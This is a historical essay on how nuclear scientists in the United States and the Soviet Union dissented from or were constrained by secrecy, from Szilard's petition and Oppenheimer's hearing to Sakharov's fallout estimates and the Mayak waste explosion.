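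Groves also looked for grounds to act against Szilard. On July 4, 1945, he asked Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, what Szilard had said to him at a meeting in Washington two years earlier. If Szilard had revealed secrets, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell's reply, printed with the request in Groves and Lindemann (1945), *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, did not help Groves. Cherwell wrote that Szilard had complained about compartmentalization and worried about an arms race, but that "his security was good to the point of brusqueness." Szilard had even declined to answer a question about work that had begun in Cherwell's own laboratory.

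The less famous signers had less protection. Officials later drew up two lists that marked each of them as "Important" or "Not Important", often with the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the lists were for retaliation. This is plausible, but the lists do not show how they were used. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that few signers were able to continue in weapons work. Many could not get a security clearance, and others no longer wanted such jobs.

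In November 1946 Groves advised David Lilienthal, who was about to take over the project as head of the new Atomic Energy Commission, to consider removing people whose loyalty was in doubt. Groves admitted that he had cleared some of them because he needed their skills. Lilienthal answered that Groves had kept them on long after Hiroshima and so evidently had not thought them very dangerous.

### The Chicago poll, and whether the petition could have mattered

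Compton also had Farrington Daniels, a chemist at the laboratory, poll its scientists in July. About two-thirds of the academic staff in the divisions he covered took part. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes.

| Procedure | Votes | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way to bring prompt surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15 |
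| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46 |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26 |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11 |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2 |

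Nichols added the first two rows and said that 61 percent favored using the bomb in a military setting. A magazine later added the second and third rows and found that 72 percent wanted a demonstration first. Both sums are correct, but some voters may have taken "military demonstration in Japan" to mean an attack on an isolated base and others an attack on a city. The poll also left out the petition's main request, that the United States publish its surrender terms before using the bomb.

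Reading the petition would probably not have changed Truman's mind. On the day Nichols forwarded it to Groves, the Army ordered its bomber commander to attack as soon after August 3 as the weather allowed. The next day the Allies issued surrender terms at Potsdam that promised Japanese soldiers could go home to peaceful lives, and Japan did not accept them. The terms did not mention the bomb or the emperor's future, so they would hardly have satisfied Szilard, but Truman could have argued that he had met the petition's main condition.

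Truman had also heard at least one objection in person. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, had dissented from the Interim Committee's advice to attack without warning. After resigning, Bard told Truman at the White House that the naval blockade made an invasion unnecessary. Truman later told Clark Clifford, one of his advisers, that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. But Clifford thought nobody had given Truman the full argument for one, because Truman was away during the critical weeks. Gest regretted that the petition never reached Truman, but agreed with the historian Barton Bernstein that the project had too much momentum by then. The objectors' best chance had been in May, before the Interim Committee made its recommendation, but Byrnes had turned Szilard away.

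### The fight over the atomic energy law

After the war, the scientists could argue in public, and Oppenheimer resigned as director of Los Alamos. In a speech on November 2, 1945, published as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), he told his former staff that he could not have spoken to them as director, and that secrecy "strikes at the very root of what science is".

A month earlier, however, he had supported a bill that many of his listeners hated. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October 1945, and War Department lawyers had written most of it. It would have created a part-time commission on which military officers could serve, and imposed long prison terms for breaking security rules. May's committee held one day of hearings, but protests by scientists, including Szilard and Harold Urey, forced it to hold another. The scientists' new associations lobbied Congress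 and the press. Truman withdrew his support. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a full-time civilian commission, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

The scientists won on civilian control but lost on secrecy. They had argued that there was "no secret to be kept", since Soviet physicists could discover the same facts. But in February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Congress tightened the bill. McMahon's section on the "dissemination" of information became one on its "control". The act, whose penalties included death, created a category called restricted data. This covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing nuclear fuel and using it for power, except what the government had declassified.

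This was the origin of the born-secret doctrine, because restricted data was secret without an official having to classify it. The act did not specify whether the doctrine applied to people who had never worked for the government. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes what happened to the first scientists to test the question, nine young researchers at the University of Pennsylvania.

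None of the nine had worked on the bomb. In the fall of 1945 they gave seminars on it, using prewar papers and Henry Smyth's official history, and then turned their notes into a textbook to show that secrecy was futile. One chapter proposed setting off a bomb with a "spherically symmetrical implosion". This was a simplified form of the Nagasaki bomb's design, and even the word "implosion" was secret.

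The publisher's reviewers were worried, so the researchers asked the War Department to confirm that they were free to publish. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, recognized that asking outsiders to delete a passage would reveal that it was correct. He recommended saying only that the project had not produced the work. Groves instead demanded that the researchers drop the section on bomb design. An official accused them of having seen secret reports, and William Stephens, who led the group, replied that "implosion" was in the dictionary. The researchers agreed to cut the section if Groves would state in writing that they were not under suspicion. He declined, saying that he had never accused them of anything.

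The new commission reopened the matter in 1947 and tried to recover the 30 or 40 copies of the original manuscript, but the publisher had lost the list of recipients. An FBI agent asked Stephens to reconstruct the list from memory, and Stephens first wanted to know what would happen to the people on it. The book came out in late 1948 without the passage and attracted almost no attention. That year the commission held a clearance hearing on Robert Vought, and one of the things counted against him was his work on the book as a graduate student.

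The authors probably could have published everything in early 1946, before the act passed, if they had not asked permission. Wellerstein doubts that defiance would have worked once the Cold War began. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* fought the government over an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The Department of Energy obtained a temporary ban but dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, so it remained unsettled how far the doctrine applied to private research.

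### Wiener refuses

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, withheld his work from the military. During the war he had developed a theory for predicting the path of an aircraft from noisy observations, so that gunners could aim ahead of it. In late 1946 a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of his report on the theory. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* published his letter of refusal in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels".

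Wiener argued that giving someone scientific information is not necessarily innocent. The experience of the atomic scientists had convinced him that scientists who do such work end up giving unlimited power to the people they least trust to use it. He thought guided missiles could serve only to kill civilians indiscriminately. He therefore decided not to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

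Wiener's position was almost the reverse of Oppenheimer's. Oppenheimer had told his staff that a scientist must share knowledge with anyone who is interested and accept the consequences. Wiener was willing to withhold results, against Merton's norm of sharing them, to keep some control over their use. He was free to do this because he had a permanent university post and did not depend on military contracts. His refusal had little practical effect on missiles because the report belonged to the government, which could supply it, as he told the researcher. A commercial publisher brought it out as a book in 1949. But Wiener showed that a mathematician outside secret work could object openly and keep his job, which no one at Los Alamos had been free to do during the war.

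### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

In October 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. The members present unanimously advised against it. They doubted that the existing design would work and thought money and nuclear material would be better spent on ordinary atomic bombs. Oppenheimer and five others also objected on moral grounds, writing that a weapon with no limit on its power might become an instrument of genocide and should never be produced. Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further in a separate statement, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

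This dissent came from people whose job was to give advice. It reached President Truman, who overruled them in January 1950. In early 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked. Bradbury later testified that Oppenheimer had neither hindered the program nor recruited anyone for it.

Oppenheimer had also made an enemy of Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the commission in 1953. Jaeggli (2022) recounts in *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name* that in 1949 Oppenheimer ridiculed Strauss's worries about exporting radioactive isotopes by ranking the isotopes between electronic devices and vitamins in importance. In December 1953 the commission gave Oppenheimer a choice between resigning as an adviser and defending himself before a security board. He replied that resigning would mean agreeing that he was unfit to serve the government.

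Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned his Communist friends and relatives before and during the war, and lies he had told investigators to protect a friend. The last charge was that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb. The closed hearing lasted four weeks in April and May 1954. The board had an FBI file of 3,000 pages, much of which his lawyers could not see. Of 40 witnesses, 28 strongly supported him. Groves defended hiring Oppenheimer but said he would not clear him under the rules of 1954. Teller testified that, judging by Oppenheimer's actions since 1945, it would be wiser not to grant clearance.

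The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer. The majority found him loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets, but objected to his associations, his lies and his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. On June 29 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his clearance by four votes to one, a day before it would have expired. Its majority based the decision on his character and associations, and said he had been entitled to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb.

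Oppenheimer probably would not have lost his clearance over his advice alone. Fermi and Rabi had condemned the hydrogen bomb in stronger terms and kept theirs, and Rabi had succeeded him as chairman of the advisory committee. Without his old associations and his lies, his opponents would have had little to use against him. But the Atomic Energy Commission had known most of those facts in 1947, when it let him keep his clearance. Since then the rules had become stricter, and powerful people had come to resent his advice and suspect his motives for giving it. If he had backed the hydrogen bomb, very probably no one would have reopened his file.

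Strauss's role is disputed. Jaeggli describes him as the driving force and reports that he had Oppenheimer's telephones illegally tapped. Teller insisted that Strauss was appalled when President Eisenhower ordered the review and had hoped to prevent it. Teller based this claim on a private conversation with a friend and ally, and the claim does not fit well with the wiretaps.

At Los Alamos a junior physicist, Fred Ribe, wrote a protest and sent copies to nearly 3,000 mail stops. He collected 282 signatures within a day and 494 in all, including more than 80 percent of the theoretical division. The signers called the board's reasoning alarming and warned that it would make scientists harder to recruit for defense laboratories. Strauss wrote back that the commission did not want "yes men" and that no one should slant advice for fear of being unpopular. He then visited the laboratory to repair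 relations, in what a local newspaper called "Operation Butter-Up". Ribe kept his job and later led the laboratory's fusion research division. Oppenheimer never regained his clearance. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

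## Soviet closed cities: privilege, secrecy and dissent, 1945 to 1980

Soviet weapons scientists depended on the state for far more than Oppenheimer did. Officials decided where many of them lived, provided their food and housing, and controlled whether they could leave town. After losing his clearance, Oppenheimer remained head of a research institute in Princeton and could live and speak as he liked.

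### Life in Arzamas-16

The government opened its main bomb laboratory in April 1946 at Sarov, a small town with a former monastery, about 250 miles from Moscow. Officials first called the site Arzamas-60, then changed the number to 16 because Arzamas was 60 kilometers away and the original name might reveal the location. By 1948 they had cut the town off completely. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017), they removed the town from maps and its residents from the census. Scientists wrote their reports by hand, because the authorities did not trust typists, and used code words such as "zero points" for neutrons. Informers were everywhere, and the top scientists had bodyguards around the clock.

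The residents also lived much better than other Soviet citizens. Lev Altshuler, a physicist who worked there, called the network of nuclear sites a "white archipelago" and recalled high salaries, good supplies of food and freedom from material worries. Sakharov moved there in 1950 and got half a comfortable cottage for his family. From its windows he could see lines of prisoners marching to work, followed by guard dogs. Eglė Rindzevičiūtė (2025), in *The politics of nuclear cultural heritage in a closed city*, reports that some 10,000 prisoners built the first settlement. The authorities then forced most of them to settle in the Soviet Far East to protect the secret.

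Nobody could enter or leave Arzamas-16 without permission. Some of the first scientists had expected to build one bomb and go home. Only leading scientists and managers received apartments in Moscow that they could visit. Igor Tamm, who headed Sakharov's group, returned to academic work in Moscow after the hydrogen bomb test of 1953, while Sakharov stayed for 18 years. Some people came to value living in a closed city. Residents of Chelyabinsk-65, a closed city that made plutonium, voted to keep it closed when the government polled them in 1989 and 1999.

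Asif Siddiqi (2021) argues in *Atomized urbanism* that the closed cities borrowed two features of the Gulag, Stalin's system of labor camps: physical isolation and language designed to hide what a place was. Isolation alone is weak evidence of borrowing, since Los Alamos also had fences, censored mail and a post office box for an address. But the police ministry that ran the camps also built the closed cities, with camp labor, so its officials could apply methods they already knew.

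Inside the fence, scientists talked fairly freely, even about politics, and could read Western journals, according to Joshua Rubenstein's introduction to *The KGB File of Andrei Sakharov*, a collection of secret police reports in the Stalin Digital Archive. The physicists could also defend their science. In June 1952 a navy newspaper attacked Einstein's theory of relativity as hostile to Marxism. Similar attacks had already ruined Soviet genetics, whose researchers had no weapon to offer the state in return for being left alone. That December, eleven physicists, including Sakharov, Tamm and Georgy Flerov, wrote to Lavrenty Beria, who ran the bomb project, that atomic technology rested on relativity and quantum theory. Beria passed the letter on to another of Stalin's deputies, and the attacks stopped.

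### Calculating an explosion by hand

Much of the mathematics was done in Moscow and Leningrad. Sergei Sobolev's group worked out how to keep the linked stages of a uranium-235 separation plant running stably, according to Bogatov and Bogatova. Leonid Kantorovich's group in Leningrad calculated the critical mass of plutonium for a bomb. Less is known about what Israel Gelfand's group did for the hydrogen bomb. One of his students admits in the National Academy of Sciences' *Israel M. Gelfand* (2024) to knowing very little about Gelfand's applied work in those years.

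Andrei Tikhonov's laboratory, which the government set up in 1948, had to predict the power of an atomic bomb before anyone tested it. It had a few mathematicians and about thirty young women who did the arithmetic. Alexander Samarskii, Tikhonov's former student, described the work to the journalist Vladimir Gubarev (2001) in *Interview with Academician A.A. Samarskii*. Physicists had used rough models that averaged conditions across the bomb. Samarskii used more exact equations, which meant dividing the problem into several hundred simpler ones. He gave each woman about ten of them, and the women passed their results to one another. This made the work about 15 times faster, and the calculation took two months. When the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949, the prediction was off by about 30 percent. The group later reduced the error to 10 percent.

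Dividing a problem up like this can go badly wrong. A simplified example is heat spreading through a row of thin layers. To find the temperature of layer $j$ a moment later, a person adjusts it toward the temperatures of its two neighbors:

$$u_j^{\text{new}} = u_j + r\,(u_{j-1} - 2u_j + u_{j+1})$$

Here $r$ is larger for longer time steps and thinner layers. Suppose rounding makes the temperatures alternately 0.001 degrees too high and too low. Each step multiplies this error by $1-4r$. If $r$ is one quarter, the error disappears after one step. If $r$ is 1, the error triples at every step and reaches 59 degrees after ten steps, even with no mistakes in the arithmetic.

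The physicist Lev Landau's group noticed a numerical instability while calculating the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, and developed a method that avoided it. Tikhonov's group, which was doing the same calculation as a check, denied that the problem existed. *Landau, Sakharov, and thermonuclear instabilities* (2019), a blog post that quotes Gennady Gorelik's book on Sakharov, recounts that the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh chaired a meeting of several days to settle the dispute. On his advice, the security general in charge of weapons development ordered everyone to accept Landau's view, and Tikhonov's group changed its method.

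Samarskii remembered the competition differently. He said rival groups appeared from time to time but always lost, and that Keldysh came to rely only on Samarskii's group. Gorelik's version seems more likely, because Samarskii was defending his own laboratory's reputation and Landau did publish a method in 1958, which Landau dated to 1951 and 1952. The project was right to have two groups check each other. But open discussion with other specialists might have ended the argument sooner, since three mathematicians in Göttingen had published a stability condition for a closely related problem in 1928.

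In Gorelik's account of the same calculation, the physicists had written the entire design of the bomb by hand on a single sheet of graph paper. The sheet disappeared at Tikhonov's institute, perhaps because someone destroyed it along with rough drafts. A senior official from the ministry came on a Saturday and questioned the institute's head of security for nearly an hour. On Monday the head of security came to work early and shot himself.

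### Secret work and open papers

Mathematicians who worked in Moscow could often keep publishing on subjects outside their secret work. Tikhonov published papers on differential equations while his laboratory was doing calculations for bombs, and Gelfand published more than 800 articles. Scientists whose whole job was secret had fewer open publications. Samarskii said that he had written about 500 classified works, and that the Academy of Sciences first elected him on the strength of a few "amateur" papers because nobody could mention the rest. Sakharov published nothing between 1949 and 1957. His 1951 work with Tamm on using magnetic fields to control fusion in a reactor was published in 1958, after the government decided to open up that field.

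Even a paper on pure mathematics needed clearance. Before a journal would take the manuscript, an expert commission at the author's institute had to certify that it contained nothing secret. A Glavlit censor then checked the page proofs against a secret list of forbidden subjects. For most mathematicians this was probably more a nuisance than a serious obstacle.

Publishing abroad was harder because it required further approval and had been politically risky since 1936, when the press attacked the mathematician Nikolai Luzin for, among other things, sending his best work to foreign journals. The rules were still tightening in 1985, when, according to Levin's *Anatomy of a Public Campaign* (2017), new regulations required unclassified papers to appear in a Soviet journal before they could be cleared for publication abroad.

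### Kapitsa, Landau and the letter of 99

Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the best-known Soviet physicists, sat on the committee that Beria chaired to oversee the atomic bomb. In October and November 1945 he wrote to Stalin to complain about Beria and ask to leave the project, and he asked Stalin to show Beria the second letter. He compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. He also thought the Soviet Union should find a cheaper route to the bomb instead of copying the American one.

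Stalin let Kapitsa leave the committee that December. In August 1946 the government dismissed him as director of the institute he had founded, and for years he did experiments in a laboratory he set up at his country house. He got the institute back in 1955, after Stalin's death and Beria's execution. Kapitsa's letters objected to how Beria ran the project and treated scientists, though people have often described him as refusing to build the bomb on moral grounds. His punishment shows how dangerous it was to criticize Beria, even though almost anyone else would probably have lost more.

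Landau refused more quietly than Kapitsa. He had spent a year in prison in 1938 and 1939 for helping to write a leaflet against Stalin, and Kapitsa had got him out. He later worked on the bomb largely because he thought it protected him. According to his colleague Isaak Khalatnikov, Landau said after Stalin died in March 1953 that he was no longer afraid and would stop working on the bomb. He handed the work over to Khalatnikov and went back to theoretical physics. The state still gave him its highest civilian honor for the hydrogen bomb, but the KGB bugged his home and the authorities did not let him travel to the West. He suffered much less for withdrawing than Kapitsa had for his letters, probably because he made no public protest and had already finished the main calculations.

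Mathematicians protested more openly in 1968. That February the police took Alexander Esenin-Volpin, a logician who campaigned for the government to obey its own laws, to a psychiatric hospital. Ninety-nine mathematicians, including Gelfand, signed a letter to the health minister and the prosecutor general demanding better treatment for him. Foreign radio stations broadcast the letter, and the hospital released Esenin-Volpin in May.

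The signers did not object to military research, so this was not the same kind of dissent as Szilard's petition. But some of them had jobs that depended on official trust. Alexander Kronrod, who ran the computing laboratory at a nuclear physics institute in Moscow, lost his post. Others lost teaching jobs or permission to travel, and Moscow University replaced the leaders of its mathematics department. Rubenstein lists similar punishments for people who signed other political petitions in those years, along with threats of arrest and confinement in psychiatric hospitals. By 1968 more than 1,500 people had signed such appeals.

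The state also kept Jews and political dissidents out of many university places, jobs and journals. *Creative Discomfort*, a study of Gelfand's seminar, describes how mathematicians built their own informal institutions in response. Gerovitch explains in *The Kitchen and the Dacha* that apartments and country houses became many mathematicians' main workplaces. Mathematicians could work at home because they needed little equipment, unlike bomb designers, who needed a laboratory.

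### Sakharov counts the victims of testing

Sakharov had turned down two offers to leave basic research, but in 1948 the state assigned him to weapons work without asking for his consent. He came to see himself as a soldier in a scientific war and worked hard to win it. His doubts grew after November 1955, when a test of his new hydrogen bomb killed a soldier in a collapsed dugout and a small girl whose ceiling fell in. At the banquet that evening, he proposed a toast that their bombs would always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who had commanded the test, answered with a dirty joke. Sakharov took this to mean that scientists should make the weapons and let others decide how to use them.

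Sakharov's first public warning began as an official assignment. In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the nuclear program, asked him for an article attacking American plans for a "clean" hydrogen bomb, which would produce little radioactive fallout. In *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, Sakharov (1958) showed that even a clean bomb would harm people, because it would still release neutrons. Nitrogen in the air absorbs them and turns into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that enters every living thing and takes more than 5,000 years to lose half its radioactivity.

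He first estimated that a one-megaton explosion, equivalent to a million tons of TNT, releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons, which produce carbon-14. Cosmic rays constantly produce carbon-14 in the same way, and scientists had measured the production rate and the resulting radioactivity of ordinary carbon. He divided the radioactivity by the production rate to find how many decays each new atom of carbon-14 would eventually add to a gram of carbon. From this he calculated that one megaton would expose each person's body to a tiny dose, 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgens, spread over thousands of years.

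Next he needed the risk from such a dose. About 2 percent of babies were born with hereditary diseases, and geneticists attributed 5 percent of these cases to natural radiation, which came to about 10 roentgens in a lifetime. That gave a risk of 0.02 × 0.05 ÷ 10, or one in 10,000 per roentgen. Sakharov tripled it to allow for cancer and other illnesses. He assumed that there was no safe threshold, so a tiny dose to billions of people would cause as many cases as a larger dose to fewer people. Finally, he supposed that the world would have 30 billion inhabitants for most of this time:

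$$30\ \text{billion} \times 0.00075 \times 0.0003 \approx 6{,}600\ \text{victims per megaton}$$

The exact product is 6,750, but Sakharov had rounded down at an earlier step. Other radioactive substances from ordinary bombs raised the total to about 10,000 victims per megaton, so he estimated about 500,000 victims from the 50 megatons that he thought countries had already tested. AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* describes the 6,600 as deaths, but his figure also included people who would fall ill.

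He also answered people who dismissed such numbers as small compared with natural radiation or car accidents. He wrote that two world wars had added less than 10 percent to the century's death rate, but that this did not make war normal. He added that a careless driver could be held responsible for an accident, but nobody could ever prove which deaths the tests had caused, and future generations could not defend themselves.

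Sakharov's estimate has held up fairly well. Frank von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, applied Sakharov's method to the 440 megatons that countries had exploded in the atmosphere by 1980 and got 3 million serious health effects from carbon-14. Modern figures give 1.3 to 5.2 million. Sakharov's population figure was probably much too high, but his cancer risk was too low, and the two errors roughly cancel out. Both estimates assume that there is no safe dose. Nobody will be able to check them directly, because the extra cases will be too few to detect among the far more numerous cases with other causes.

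Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, personally approved a popular version of Sakharov's article, which appeared in several languages in a magazine for foreign readers but not for the Soviet public. The technical version came out in a Soviet journal in June 1958. Sakharov got permission to publish a serious safety concern about his own work, but at a time when the government had suspended its nuclear tests and wanted to embarrass the United States for continuing. The Soviet Union resumed testing that September, over his objections.

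### Two failures with Khrushchev

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958. On July 10, 1961, Khrushchev told nuclear scientists at a meeting in the Kremlin that the Soviet Union would soon resume testing. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would help the Americans improve their weapons and damage disarmament talks. At dinner afterward, Khrushchev lectured him in front of the others for half an hour or more. "Leave politics to us – we're the specialists," he said, as Sakharov recalled. He added that he would be a jellyfish and not the head of the government if he listened to people like Sakharov.

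Sakharov obeyed and directed work on the most powerful bomb ever tested, which exploded over the Arctic on October 30, 1961. He had roughly halved its planned power of 100 megatons to reduce the harm. By his estimate of 10,000 victims per megaton, it would still injure or kill about half a million people over thousands of years. The government gave him his third medal as a Hero of Socialist Labor.

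The next year he tried to stop a single test. Arzamas-16 and a rival laboratory in the Urals had designed nearly identical warheads, and the government planned to test both. According to *Chapter 3. «The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, part of an online biography of Sakharov, he first tried and failed to persuade Yefim Slavsky, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons. He then offered the head of the rival laboratory a deal in which Arzamas-16 would give up testing its own bomb. The rival bomb exploded on September 25, 1962, with the power its designers had predicted, but it was somewhat heavier than the Arzamas-16 design, and the second test stayed on the schedule. Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev, without success. The second test took place on September 27, several hours earlier than planned, because Slavsky had secretly changed the time so that Sakharov could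 not interfere.

Sakharov put his head down on his desk and wept. He later called it the most terrible lesson of his life: "you can't sit on two chairs at once." The second test was not quite as pointless as he believed, because the military had a reason to want the lighter warhead. But he was asking the government to skip one test, not to give up a weapon. He could not prevent the test even though he knew as much about these bombs as anyone alive and could call the head of government.

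### Did he help bring about the test ban?

Talks on a complete test ban had stalled because the two sides could not agree on how to detect underground explosions. In the spring of 1963 Viktor Adamsky, who worked under Sakharov, suggested banning tests everywhere except underground, which would end most of the fallout and avoid the dispute over inspections. Adamsky wrote a memo to Khrushchev, and Sakharov used his connections to get the idea to the leadership quickly. Khrushchev proposed such a ban on July 2, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the treaty in Moscow on August 5.

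AIP credits Sakharov with convincing the leadership to accept a ban on atmospheric tests, and Sakharov was proud of his part. But President Eisenhower had already proposed starting with such a ban, and Khrushchev had rejected it. Since then, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and protests against fallout had spread around the world. The main evidence for Sakharov's influence is also his own memoirs. Most likely, Khrushchev already wanted an agreement and the memo gave him a practical one at the right moment. The treaty let both countries keep developing weapons through underground tests, so this time Sakharov was not asking Khrushchev to give up much.

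The effect of his 1958 articles is even less certain. EBSCO's *Andrei Sakharov* notes that his arguments reached Khrushchev before the Soviet Union joined that year's informal pause in testing, but calls their influence unclear.

Sakharov stayed at Arzamas-16 after the treaty, partly because he thought his presence might matter in a future crisis. People often make this argument for staying in an institution they disagree with. In his case, the events of 1963 give it some support, but those of 1961 and 1962 count against it.

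### The 1968 essay and the long delay before exile

Sakharov's objections gradually extended beyond weapons. In 1967 he wrote to Khrushchev's successor, Leonid Brezhnev, in defense of imprisoned dissidents, and lost his post as head of a department, though he remained deputy scientific director of the laboratory. The next spring he circulated a typescript essay, "Progress, Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom," in which he argued that the Soviet Union and the United States had to cooperate to avoid nuclear war and famine, and that people needed freedom of thought to solve such problems. The *New York Times* reported on the essay on July 11, 1968, and later printed it in full. The authorities removed him from secret work that July. In 1969 he returned to the Moscow physics institute where he had started his career.

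He then spent more than a decade criticizing the government from Moscow, attending political trials and meeting foreign journalists. Less famous people went to labor camps for much milder acts. In 1966 a court had sent the writers Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel to camps for publishing fiction abroad.

Sakharov's usefulness had protected him from the start. In 1948 he refused a security general's invitation to join the Communist Party and condemned Stalin's mass arrests to the general's face, but was not punished. After 1968 the state no longer needed his designs, but he was still a member of the Academy of Sciences and a three-time Hero of Socialist Labor. The KGB's first reports on his essay were cautious. Its chairman, Yuri Andropov, suggested that a senior party official talk to him, and the KGB did not bug his apartment until 1970, after the Politburo, the party's top leadership, gave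 permission. Officials wrote his name into some reports by hand so that KGB typists would not see it.

Sakharov's fame abroad probably protected him more over time, especially after he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. The government wanted better relations with the West and knew that a trial would attract attention. Because Sakharov knew how Soviet hydrogen bombs worked, it also could not easily expel him as it had the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn. Andropov and two other officials proposed sending him away from Moscow in 1975, but the leadership did not do so.

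This restraint ended after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Relations with the West collapsed, so punishing Sakharov would do less further damage, and Moscow was due to host the Olympics in the summer of 1980. In interviews with foreign reporters, he called for the troops to leave and said Moscow should not host the Games unless they did. On January 22, 1980, KGB officers stopped him on his way to work and put him on a plane to Gorky, an industrial city closed to foreigners. According to *Chapter 6. In Exile*, he was neither charged nor tried. The government took back his awards, posted a policeman at his door and confiscated his mail. He could still do physics, and colleagues from Moscow visited him 23 times before Mikhail Gorbachev let him return in December 1986.

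The documents do not fully explain why the leadership waited so long. In 1991 the KGB told Sakharov's widow, Elena Bonner, that it had destroyed 583 volumes of its files on the couple. The surviving reports were written for the party leadership in the language officials used in public, so they may leave out the real arguments for leaving him alone.

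## Accidents and ignored warnings in the Soviet nuclear industry, 1949 to 1992

Sakharov warned about harm from fallout that Soviet leaders had decided to accept. Warnings about accidents should have been easier to act on, since nobody in the government wanted a waste tank or a reactor to explode. But the Ministry of Medium Machine Building failed to act on several of them. The ministry, whose name was deliberately dull, ran the closed nuclear cities and made plutonium for bombs, and one of its institutes designed the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986.

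### The Techa River and the Mayak explosion

The Mayak works, in a closed city in the southern Urals then called Chelyabinsk-40, extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel. The process left large amounts of radioactive liquid, and from 1949 the works discharged much of it into a small river, the Techa. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*, a study of women who lived along the river, estimates that the discharges totaled 76 million cubic meters and contained 2.75 million curies. A curie is roughly the radioactivity of one gram of radium. About 95 percent of this radioactivity entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951.

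People downstream drank the water and cooked with it. According to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, 23,500 people lived in 41 villages below the plant in 1950. Officials later barred them from the river and moved many away, but did not tell them the water was radioactive.

From 1951 the works put much of its waste into a nearby lake instead, and it kept some of the most dangerous liquid in underground steel tanks. Radioactive decay heated the liquid, so the tanks needed constant cooling. The cooling of one tank failed, the liquid dried out, and the salts left behind exploded on September 29, 1957. The chemical explosion threw out about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of it fell close to the tank, but the wind carried about 2 million curies northeast over a strip about 300 kilometers long.

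Officials evacuated about a thousand people from the nearest villages in about the first ten days. They evacuated more than 10,000 in all, but many spent months on contaminated land first, and nobody told them why they had to leave. A Chelyabinsk newspaper explained the strange glow in the sky as northern lights. The number of deaths is unknown. Some accounts give 200 or more, but the evidence is weak.

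### How Medvedev exposed the explosion

The biologist Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet exile in London, made the accident public in a *New Scientist* essay, *Two decades of dissidence* (Medvedev, 1976). He gave it a few paragraphs in a longer argument about how Soviet scientists had turned against Khrushchev. He wrote that nuclear scientists had often warned about the primitive way the industry buried its waste, and that nobody had taken them seriously. Officials had rejected sinking the waste in the deep ocean as too slow and expensive.

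He also described an earlier warning from geneticists, whose field Stalin had suppressed. In 1955 and 1956, they tried to persuade physicists that radiation could cause hereditary damage. Several hundred people signed an appeal to restore genetics. Igor Kurchatov gave it to Khrushchev, who was furious. After the explosion, Medvedev wrote, no laboratory in the country could routinely check patients' chromosomes for radiation damage. The government then had to allow genetics again, at least in medicine and radiation research.

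Medvedev wrongly dated the explosion to 1958 and wrongly blamed it on nuclear reactions in buried waste. Soviet officials denied the story, as did Sir John Hill, chairman of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority. Hill called it "rubbish" and a "figment of the imagination", according to smothpubs (2013), a blog that also describes a wider effort by Western nuclear officials to defend their industry's safety record. The blog is not a strong source, but the motive it describes is plausible.

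Medvedev responded by looking for proof in Soviet scientific journals, and published the results in a 1979 book, *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals*. Biologists had written many papers on how radioactive strontium and cesium moved through lakes, soil, plants and animals. They avoided saying where the contamination came from, and in some papers they wrote as if scientists had spread it on purpose. Medvedev argued that no responsible scientist would contaminate whole lakes and so much land for an experiment. The details pointed to the Urals, and one paper mentioned Chelyabinsk. He could also estimate when the contamination happened from how long the plants and animals had lived with it.

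Soviet censors had evidently checked each paper for forbidden facts without considering what a reader could infer from all the papers together. In 1942, Flerov had made a similar inference from the absence of papers.

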